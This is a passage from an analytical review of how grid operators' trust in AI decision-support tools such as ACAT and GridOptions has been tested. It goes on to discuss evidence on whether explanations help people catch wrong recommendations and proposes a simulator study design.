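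These faults need different fixes. Replacing bus numbers with names is a small change to the display. The excessive load shedding is a fault in the recommendations, and a clearer explanation of why ACAT recommended cutting off customers wouldn't have made the recommendation better. Wenskovitch and colleagues similarly conclude that developers may have to improve a tool's performance as well as its transparency to earn trust.

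The engineer completed every scenario without shedding load, although a few solutions left some violations unresolved. Many of the refusals were therefore probably justified, and low trust may have been the right response to an early prototype. We can't tell from the pilot, because the researchers didn't classify each recommendation as right or wrong.

Unfamiliarity also played a part, since the engineer reported having too little experience with ACAT to know how reliable it was. The manual was new to the engineer too, but anyone with control room experience is used to working from written procedures rather than a neural network's advice.

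### Eight operators in TenneT's control room

Operators responded much more favourably to GridOptions, which gives them several switching strategies to compare. Viebahn and colleagues tested it in the control room with one operator at a time. The researchers included TenneT staff, so the company was partly evaluating its own product. All eight of the tool's users took part, so the results can't be skewed by sceptics staying away.

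In the first round, each operator filled in a questionnaire about trust in AI and then did a guided walkthrough of 11 small tasks, each with a known correct action. The researchers counted a task as a complete success if the operator finished it alone, a partial success if the operator needed help, and a failure if the operator gave up or wrongly believed it was finished.

In the second round, the researchers gave three of the eight a few broader tasks and recorded them as they worked in their own way. The three then rated workload on the NASA questionnaire and usability on the System Usability Scale, a standard set of ten statements about matters such as ease of use.

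| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |
| Match with the expected steps | 100 | 3 |
| Consistency between operators | 99.3 | 3 |

Four operators completed the walkthrough without help. Two needed help only near the end, with the drawings that show which switches to open or close. The other two asked for help more often, but nobody failed a task.

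The paper reports a standard deviation of 6.1 points for the task scores, which can't be right if a flawless walkthrough scores 100. With four operators at 100 and an average of 90, the other four must average 80, so the standard deviation is at least 10. The printed figure may be a standard error, which measures uncertainty about the average. The operators varied more than the paper's table suggests, which matters to a company planning its training.

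### Who was in the smaller group?

The researchers picked two of the three operators for the second round because they had excelled in the first, and the researchers wanted to measure the tool without the effects of unfamiliarity. They added a third operator with weaker results as a check. This is a reasonable way to find out how the interface works for practised users, but a poor way to estimate what all eight operators would say, since at least one of the two who had needed the most help never rated the tool's usability or workload.

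The workload score of 0 comes from operators who were doing a few tasks with a researcher beside them and, as far as the paper describes, no emergency to deal with. It is the lowest possible score, so it couldn't fall if TenneT improved the tool. Calm conditions are fairly realistic for GridOptions, which is a planning tool, but we can learn little from the score about workload on an evening like the one Koster observed, when a line reached 120% of its limit and alarms went off.

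Operators gave GridOptions a high usability score overall. Their least favourable answers, 3 or 4 out of 5, were on whether the tool was well integrated. It was a separate program with its own screens, so TenneT has a specific problem to work on.

The last two measures in the table were new. The researchers wrote down the sequence of perceptions, decisions and clicks they expected and compared it with the recordings. The operators followed it almost exactly, though they sometimes skipped the substation drawing. This suggests that the interface guides people through the work as its designers intended. However, the score could be misleading as a measure of safety, because an operator who noticed something odd in a strategy and left the expected sequence to investigate would lower it.

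The test included no situation in which GridOptions offered a poor solution, which is the most important gap Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge. They also say that the operators made too few mistakes to show how well people recover from them, and that a heavier workload might change the results. Unlike PNNL, which compared the same person's work with and without a tool, TenneT had no comparison group, so its test can't show whether operators make better plans, work faster or need less redispatch with GridOptions than without it.

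### How much can eight people show?

None of the eight operators failed a task in the walkthrough. They were the tool's only users, so their failure rate of zero that day has no sampling error. The failure rate for future users, such as newly promoted senior operators or staff at another company, is uncertain.

Suppose each future user has the same chance p of failing at least one task, and treat the eight as a random sample of such people. The probability that all eight get through is (1 − p)⁸. The largest failure rate that is still compatible with this result, at a one-sided 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

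(1 − p)⁸ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31.

A failure rate of up to about 31% among future users is therefore still possible. The same calculation for other sample sizes shows how slowly certainty grows:

| People tested, with no failures | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Failure here means being unable to finish a step even with help. Four of the eight operators did not meet the stricter standard of completing the walkthrough alone. The 95% interval for the share of future users who would not meet it is about 16% to 84%, so the study is a poor basis for predicting how much support a new group would need.

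No transmission system operator is likely to have 299 senior operators to spare. Researchers can gather more evidence by giving each person many scenarios, but the results from one person resemble one another and count for less than the same number of results from different people. Statisticians often approximate this with

effective sample = n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × r),

where n is the number of people, m the number of decisions each makes, and r how strongly one person's results are correlated. If eight operators each made 20 decisions and r were 0.2, the 160 decisions would be worth about 33 independent ones. Without a single failure among them, the upper limit would be roughly 9%. That is a large improvement on 31% for perhaps a day of each operator's time. Pooling operators from several companies would help more, provided that their tools and procedures were similar enough to compare.

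PNNL's pilot has the same problem more severely. Seven scenarios can show a good deal about how one engineer responds to ACAT, but almost nothing about how much engineers differ. Its most useful findings don't depend on the sample size, since one competent person can discover that a tool uses bus numbers where operators use names.

### Why trust and usability don't measure good decisions

Leyli-abadi and colleagues judge decision support partly by how far it encourages "appropriate trust", alongside decision-making, continuous learning and motivation. Trust is appropriate when it matches how reliable the tool is, so nobody can tell whether a score of 69.2 is too high or too low without knowing how often the tool's strategies are good. TenneT's questionnaire also asked mainly about AI tools in general. The operators had little familiarity with them, were neutral about relying on them and were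 positive about their potential. These general attitudes don't show whether an operator would trust the right strategy on a particular evening.

An invented example makes the difference clearer. A tool gives 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. Three operators respond in different ways:

| Operator | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
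|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 | 10 | 100 | 90 |
| Checks each one and is cautious | 80 | 0 | 80 | 90 |
| Rejects one in five at random | 72 | 8 | 80 | 74 |

The second and third operators accept recommendations equally often and might well report the same level of trust, but the second makes far better decisions. The first and second make the same number of correct decisions, but one carries out ten wrong actions while the other refuses ten good ones. If the wrong actions include cutting off a town, the more cautious operator is much safer.

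A test that contains only good recommendations can't properly distinguish these operators. The first would score highest, because accepting every recommendation is the right strategy when none are wrong. TenneT's test couldn't have detected an operator who accepts everything.

PNNL's pilot found the opposite mismatch between trust and performance. The engineer distrusted ACAT in the scenario with the lost line but produced a better solution with it. Trust and performance have also diverged in experiments outside the grid. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, more transparent advice led to faster correct decisions without changing people's trust.

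Workload and speed have the same weakness as trust. In the PNNL pilot, the engineer's heart rate variability stayed higher in trials that took less than five minutes. Wenskovitch and colleagues suggest that operators' overall workload might fall if they trusted ACAT enough to accept its recommendations quickly. It might, but some of the reduction would come from skipping checks. In two scenarios, the engineer took longer with ACAT partly because of additional checks on its advice, which are sensible with an unproven tool. A study that treated all extra time as a drawback would rate both the tool and the engineer worse because of those checks.

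A usable interface makes every recommendation easier to carry out, whether right or wrong. Usability still matters, because operators won't use a tool they can't read in time, as ACAT showed. Usability scores can reveal why people avoid a tool, but researchers have to score operators' decisions to find out whether they decide well with it.

### What the studies tested of the protocol

Both studies examined parts of the exchange between a person and a tool, but neither set out to test an interaction protocol. The following table compares what they covered with the questions that a protocol has to answer:

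| Part of the protocol | PNNL pilot | GridOptions test |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | The engineer made every decision | The operators made every decision |
| Timing of alerts | Not tested | Not tested; operators opened the tool themselves |
| Content | Revealed missing names and details | Showed that operators could find the information |
| Refusal | The engineer often ignored advice, but nobody counted right and wrong refusals | No poor recommendation to refuse |
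| Failure | Contingency analysis failed in one scenario | Not tested |
| Record | Logged actions on the grid and gathered comments in interviews | Recorded three operators for analysis |

The failure in PNNL's hard scenario was the closest either study came to testing a fallback. The engineer could rely on ACAT's recommendation and the manual in one trial, but only on the manual and personal experience in the other. The final results were about equally good. This is mildly encouraging, but the engineer had already solved the scenario once before the trial without ACAT, and the software was already lost when the scenario began. An operator whose tool stops halfway through an emergency also has to work out what the tool had already done.

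Neither study compared alternative explanations, alert rules or ways of overriding the tool, so the results can show only how people responded to one design, not which protocol works better.

A stronger study could combine the best features of both, with working operators as participants, PNNL's comparison with and without the tool, and some recommendations that the researchers know to be wrong. The researchers could use the two penalties to score each final decision by simulation, even where several solutions are acceptable. For each scenario, half the operators should use the tool on their first attempt and the other half on their second, so that practice helps both conditions equally. PNNL couldn't balance the order this way because it had only one participant.

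### AI4REALNET's evaluation plan

AI4REALNET, the European project that includes TenneT, has prepared the most ambitious evaluation of this kind. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers the year to September 2025, describes a framework with 62 indicators and 12 scenarios across the project's three sectors. The project's *Evaluation and test protocols* divides the work into two validation campaigns in simulated environments. According to CORDIS, the protocol covers technical performance, robustness and safety, and the best balance between the AI and the human.

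Parts of the plan address gaps in the earlier studies. Programs simulate cyberattacks and failures, and the researchers measure how well the AI system recovers. Other tests use InteractiveAI, the project's interface for operators, to assess workload, trust and user experience. The researchers also want to measure longer-term effects that a single session can't show, such as whether people and AI learn from each other and whether people keep their autonomy.

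The robustness tests could show that an AI agent copes with corrupted measurements, but testing whether an operator notices when it doesn't requires people in the experiment.

Comparing two designs on all 62 indicators also risks false positives. At the usual 5% threshold, researchers could expect about three "significant" differences even if the designs were equally good. They can reduce this risk by choosing one or two main outcomes in advance, such as the share of wrong recommendations that operators accept, and treating the rest as supporting evidence.

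Results from operators have been slow to appear. According to a February 2026 presentation to LF Energy, the team planned to bring the software components together at RTE in April, with further releases in September 2026 and in March 2027, when the project ends. In June 2026, Enlit World reported the open-source release of AINETUS. Neither account gives results from tests with operators, nor does the official report for the year to September 2025. Of the project's publications listed on CORDIS, only the one on the GridOptions test has a title that describes a user test of a grid tool.

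Follow-up work to the two studies is at a similar stage. TenneT's newer designs for two-way teamwork have had expert reviews but no trial with operators. Picault and Goubet set out an evaluation strategy for RTE's language-model assistant and list usability and trust among the open problems.

PNNL's team planned a larger study with several engineers. In its brochure *Human Factors Research for a Safer, More Reliable Grid*, the laboratory now offers to help developers calibrate trust and set requirements for explanations, but it reports no new trial. In July 2026, AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* described a partnership with Amazon Web Services to test AI tools in the same replica control room. The partnership aims in part to reduce the burden on operators, so workload would be an obvious measure.

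### Measuring operators on shift

In *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms*, Afzal, Prouzeau and colleagues (2022) measured the mental load of operators who run Australia's electricity market and its long interconnected grid. The operators were not using an AI recommender. The researchers used questionnaires, physiological measurements and eye-tracking glasses, both in training scenarios and during regular operations. Mental load varied between normal and unexpected events, between people in the same session and between different parts of a session.

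Because of that variation, average workload can be misleading. A tool could lower the average over a shift and still raise workload in the ten minutes after a line trips, when the operator has the least attention to spare.

*Control Room Operators' Cue Utilization Predicts Cognitive Resource Consumption* reports similar measurements from four control rooms for local distribution grids. Staff could wear eye-tracking glasses and a near-infrared sensor while doing their normal work for two 20-minute periods, one near the start of a shift and one near the end.

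TenneT could use the same methods to check whether its workload score of 0 also applies during real shifts. It could compare periods with and without GridOptions and look separately at quiet and busy hours. Eye tracking would show whether operators look at the detailed line loadings before they choose a strategy or rely on the overview table alone. Tests with deliberately wrong recommendations should be done in a simulator, where accepting one can't cause an outage.

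## Do explanations help people notice a wrong recommendation?

Some explanations help people notice a wrong recommendation, but many don't. In controlled studies, explanations have often made people more willing to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made mistakes quick to spot. Nearly all of this evidence comes from settings other than power grid operation.

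### Two rates instead of one

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, defines appropriate reliance as telling right advice from wrong and acting accordingly. Measuring it requires both the share of right recommendations that people accept and the share of wrong ones that they reject (the error-catching rate).

It can fall while overall accuracy rises. Suppose a tool gives 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, and a grid company adds explanations:

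| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 90) | 75 | 84 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected (of 10) | 6 | 3 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 81 | 87 |
| Wrong actions carried out | 4 | 7 |

Operators' overall accuracy rises from 81% to 87%, but the share of wrong recommendations they catch falls from 60% to 30%. Out of 100 recommendations, they accept nine more good ones but also carry out three more bad ones. The company is worse off if carrying out a bad recommendation does more than three times as much harm as rejecting a good one.

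The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations measures how well people tell the two apart. Someone who accepts advice at random has an expected gap of zero, however often they accept it. Without explanations, these operators accept 83% of right recommendations and 40% of wrong ones, a gap of 43 points. With explanations, the gap shrinks to 23 points.

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) reports a similar result. In its experiment, 108 people each answered 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. The paper's counts imply that accuracy rose from 65% to 68% overall, but fell from 42% to 26% on the questions where the AI was wrong. On those questions, people abandoned 94 of the 203 answers they had initially got right.

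Scoring is harder on the grid because an operator who rejects a wrong recommendation still has to find a good remedy, and because a tool can also be wrong by failing to flag a problem. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that people acted on wrong alerts and missed errors that the software hadn't flagged. However, correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors, so removing the software would also have led to errors.

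### Plant simulators and air traffic control

Process plants have control rooms much like the grid's. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) had 92 volunteers handle three safety-related events in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The four groups differed in their alarm displays and in whether their procedures came on paper, on a screen or from an AI-based tool. The group with prioritised alarms and paper procedures rated its procedural support slightly higher than the other groups rated theirs, but the ratings don't measure whether participants caught errors.

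Another experiment with the simulated plant compared 23 people without the AI tool and 25 with it. Most were students, many of them in chemical engineering. Those with the tool responded faster in two of three scenarios, but they did worse when researchers interrupted them to ask about the state of the plant and what would happen next. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how they rated their own awareness. People who know less about the state of a plant have less to compare a recommendation with, which is a reason to expect them to miss more wrong recommendations, though the experiment didn't test that directly.

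The air traffic control studies used professionals. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) tested two AI agents in simulations based on the training course at NATS, a British air traffic control company. One agent, Hawk, follows rules drawn from interviews with experts. The other, Falcon, searches for efficient joint plans for the aircraft. Instructors watched each agent control traffic for three half-hour sessions and graded it much as they would a trainee.

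Both agents failed on safety in January 2025. Hawk passed in three other areas in August but failed on safety again. Falcon had never let aircraft get too close, but the instructors marked it down because its instructions didn't guarantee a safe distance if something unexpected happened. Professionals can therefore recognise a poor decision before it causes harm. But the test didn't measure whether people notice wrong advice while they work, because the instructors only had to judge the agents, while a controller who receives advice also has to manage traffic.

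*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) addressed that question more directly. Controllers thought aloud as they watched the same two agents, with displays showing the aircraft that each agent treated as relevant to its decision and, for Falcon, its full plans. They noticed, for example, that Hawk was treating one aircraft catching up with another as a concern when their speeds differed by only 12 knots. Falcon's plans were useful but took a lot of interpreting. The displays let controllers compare the agent's picture of the traffic with their own, which is a promising way to find mistakes. But the researchers didn't count the mistakes that controllers missed or compare the results with a version that lacked the displays.

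*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training. Participants saw an AI's solution to a conflict between aircraft, either by itself or with a heatmap of the alternatives the software had explored. The heatmap reduced mental workload, measured from brain activity, and made both groups more willing to use the tool. Lower workload can also mean less checking, so these results don't show whether the heatmap helps people catch errors.

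### How explanations can increase over-reliance

Early experiments gave little support for the idea that people who see faulty reasoning in an explanation will become suspicious of the answer. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, summarise work in which explanations, even some written by people, increased reliance on both right and wrong predictions. Researchers have suggested that the mere presence of an explanation either increases trust or fixes people's attention on the AI's answer.

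The pattern persists in newer work. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable. The AI's advice was right 75% of the time. Some people saw only its overall verdict. Others also saw a written explanation, separate verdicts based on the photographs and the technical details, or both:

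| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts and explanations | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

People followed the AI more often but were hardly any better at knowing when to follow it. The gap between how often they accepted right advice and how often they accepted wrong advice rose only from 11.6 to 12.8 points.

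Averaged over the versions with and without separate verdicts, explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People caught 37.7% of errors with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference small enough to be chance. Separate verdicts reduced error-catching more, from 41.9% to 35.8%.

These verdicts influenced people's decisions when they agreed with each other but had little effect when they disagreed. People took agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was wrong equally often in both cases. Grid operators could make the same mistake if two forecasts favour the same switching plan. If both forecasts start from the same wrong breaker position, their agreement is not evidence that the plan is safe.

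Letting people explore the model's reasoning may not be enough either. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) showed people the intermediate features behind a prediction, such as a "plaque" on the skin, and let them change a feature to see whether the prediction changed. Twelve dermatology professionals and trainees diagnosed skin conditions, and 104 lay people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack. The explanations brought people's decisions closer to the model's without significantly improving accuracy. Only 7 of the 12 dermatology participants changed any features.

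### Making people think first

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into those that help people understand the AI and its reliability and those that get people to consider the evidence for themselves. The second group includes evaluative AI and "cognitive forcing", which interrupts quick acceptance, for instance by making people wait before they see the AI's explanation.

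Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which cognitive forcing made people accept fewer wrong predictions, but also fewer right ones. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose its display based on operators' preferences could choose a worse one.

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's gives people something to compare with it, but doesn't always stop them from accepting a wrong recommendation. Everyone in the experiment by Chen and colleagues answered first, and they still gave up almost half of their right answers when the AI disagreed. Answering first may still help compared with not doing so.

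Chen and colleagues then compared six forms of support, with 18 people for each. Showing how confident the AI was improved accuracy. Neither asking people to enter their own confidence nor prompting them with AI-generated questions significantly improved it. The paper contradicts itself on whether written or visual explanations helped. Its accuracy results for the six forms also combine cases where the AI's advice was right with cases where it was wrong, so they can't show which form best helped people notice wrong advice.

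### When checking is cheaper than solving

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggested that so many explanations had failed because people have little reason to check an explanation when checking takes about as much effort as doing the task. They tested this in five online studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw an explanation, the AI's proposed path, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

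The results depended on the maze and on the form of the explanation:

- On small and medium mazes, a highlighted path didn't reduce over-reliance. On large mazes, which were hard to solve alone, it did.
- A written path ("left, up, right...") worked worse than a highlighted one, and no better than having no explanation.
- When the path changed colour after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw this version, however.
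- People relied less on wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

The written and highlighted paths contained the same information. What differed was how long it took to find the wall.

A simplified version of the argument makes the conditions explicit. Let c be the effort of checking a recommendation, s the effort of solving the problem alone, p the chance that the recommendation is wrong, and H the harm that catching the mistake would prevent, in the same units as effort. Checking is worthwhile when

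c < s and c < p × H.

In the low-voltage case at HOLSTO, suppose the operator would need eight minutes to solve the problem alone and the deadline is in five. A chart of the measurements that influenced the tool leaves the operator with nearly all the work, because it doesn't show what the voltage will be after the action. A simulated result that takes one minute to read lets the operator check the recommendation in time.

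The second condition helps explain why operators disengage from tools that nearly always work. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports this problem among experts as well as novices. In the formula, if wrong recommendations become ten times rarer, a check must take a tenth of the effort to be equally worthwhile. A company that improves its tool may therefore need to improve the checks as well.

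*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) provides weak additional support for letting people test the advice. In this cybersecurity study, 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students classified alerts. They were right 78% of the time when the display showed what would change the AI's recommendation, 65% when it showed only the AI's confidence, and 82% when it combined confidence with a written reason. The "what would change" display also led to the highest workload and the slowest decisions. Rajhans works for a company that sells security software, each person did only four tasks per design, and the paper reports only overall accuracy, not how often people noticed wrong recommendations.

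### What carries over to grid operators?

Grid operators have some advantages over people who solve mazes online. They know the equipment, their decisions have serious consequences, and they already test actions in a simulator. The maze results support showing operators an action's simulated outcome before the tool's reasons.

But in the mazes, people could see the walls for themselves. On the grid, the recommendation and the simulation may both rely on the same outdated breaker position, so a quick check may leave the operator more confident in a bad recommendation. A useful check needs some independent evidence, such as the age of each measurement or a second reading from the substation.

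Experience offers only partial protection against wrong recommendations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. The supposed AI gave ten correct suggestions to establish its credibility, then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experiment didn't compare explanations, and a tool that is wrong in 12 of 40 cases would be unusually poor, so these figures can't be used to predict how often control room operators would be misled.

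Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested advice under a much tighter deadline than a grid operator's. They had 72 psychology students steer a simulated ship away from collisions, with eight seconds to act after each recommendation. The aid gave the wrong direction in 4 of the 32 cases that needed a turn. The students had learned beforehand which factors the aid considered, and they followed it more and performed better than people in an earlier study. The aid's method had also changed since that study, so the instructions may not fully explain the improvement. In a second experiment, showing the aid's confidence next to each recommendation brought no benefit. It seems sensible to teach operators how a tool works during training rather than during an emergency.

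When two operators share responsibility, one may catch a mistake that the other misses, but each may also assume that the other has checked. The experiments with mazes, cars and meals tested people individually, so they can't show which effect is stronger.

Some explanations may be more useful after a decision has been made. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, told 70 online participants that a simulated robot had failed and asked them to find the cause. Images of the scene that the robot's software had predicted helped them find it. Engineers could use similar explanations to investigate overridden recommendations, even if the explanations were too slow for operators to use when making decisions.

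### An experiment for the grid

A simulator study could test these ideas on working operators from several grid companies. Each operator would use two displays in turn, with the same quality of recommendations on both:

- Reasons: the recommendation, a written explanation, and the measurements that influenced it most.
- Quick check: the recommendation, the simulated state of the grid after the action and after the worst next failure, the age of the measurements, and any checks that the software skipped.

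Each operator would receive 40 recommendations, 20 on each display, and two of each 20 would be wrong. The first few should always be right so that operators can develop trust. Researchers should tell operators that the tool can be wrong but not how often, as Pharmer and colleagues did. Half the scenarios could have a five-minute deadline and half a 15-minute one, so all 40 would take just under seven hours.

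Researchers should plant at least three kinds of error. The first would show up in the simulation, for example a plan that leaves the voltage too low. The second would come from an outdated breaker position that makes both the recommendation and the simulation wrong, so operators could detect it only from the age of the measurement. The third would be a plan that relieves the overload but cuts off customers unnecessarily. Researchers would rotate the errors among operators so that each kind appeared equally often with each display, and half the operators would start with each display.

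A panel of experienced operators should first judge independently which recommendations are wrong. Experts don't always agree. When at least seven air traffic instructors graded each of 19 simulations, Carvell and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.59 between their scores, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers should drop any recommendation the panel disagrees on.

The main outcome would be the share of wrong recommendations operators carry out. The share of correct recommendations they reject would show whether the display had merely made them more suspicious. Researchers should also score the final state of the grid, record whether operators used the check, and time them on a few problems without the tool. The last two measurements would show whether operators check more when checking is much faster than solving the problem themselves.

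To estimate the sample, let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of wrong recommendations that operators accept with each display. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold, the number of independent decisions needed per display is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

If the quick check cut acceptance of wrong recommendations from 40% to 20%, n would be 79. Each person serves as their own comparison, which reduces the number of operators needed. With a correlation of 0.2 between one operator's decisions and two wrong recommendations per display, the study needs roughly n × (1 − 0.2) / 2 operators:

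| Wrong recommendations accepted | Independent decisions per display | Operators needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40% with reasons, 20% with quick check | 79 | 32 |
| 40% with reasons, 30% with quick check | 354 | 142 |
| 42% with reasons, 36% with quick check | 1,034 | 414 |

The last row has about the same six-point difference that Mishra and colleagues found for separate verdicts. That effect is too small for a study of grid operators to detect, but recruiting 32 people from several companies seems feasible. If TenneT's eight GridOptions users were the only participants, each would have to face 16 wrong recommendations to detect even the largest effect. If one recommendation in ten were wrong, each user would need to complete 160 scenarios, which would take about 27 hours in the simulator.

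The acceptance rates and the correlation are guesses, so a small pilot should estimate them before the main study. The calculation also assumes that the displays affect operators in similar ways and that habits learned with one don't carry over to the other. Adding a third display, such as one that prompts operators to write their own plan before they see the tool's, would require more people or more time. That display would suit a separate study of day-ahead planning, where operators have time to write a plan.
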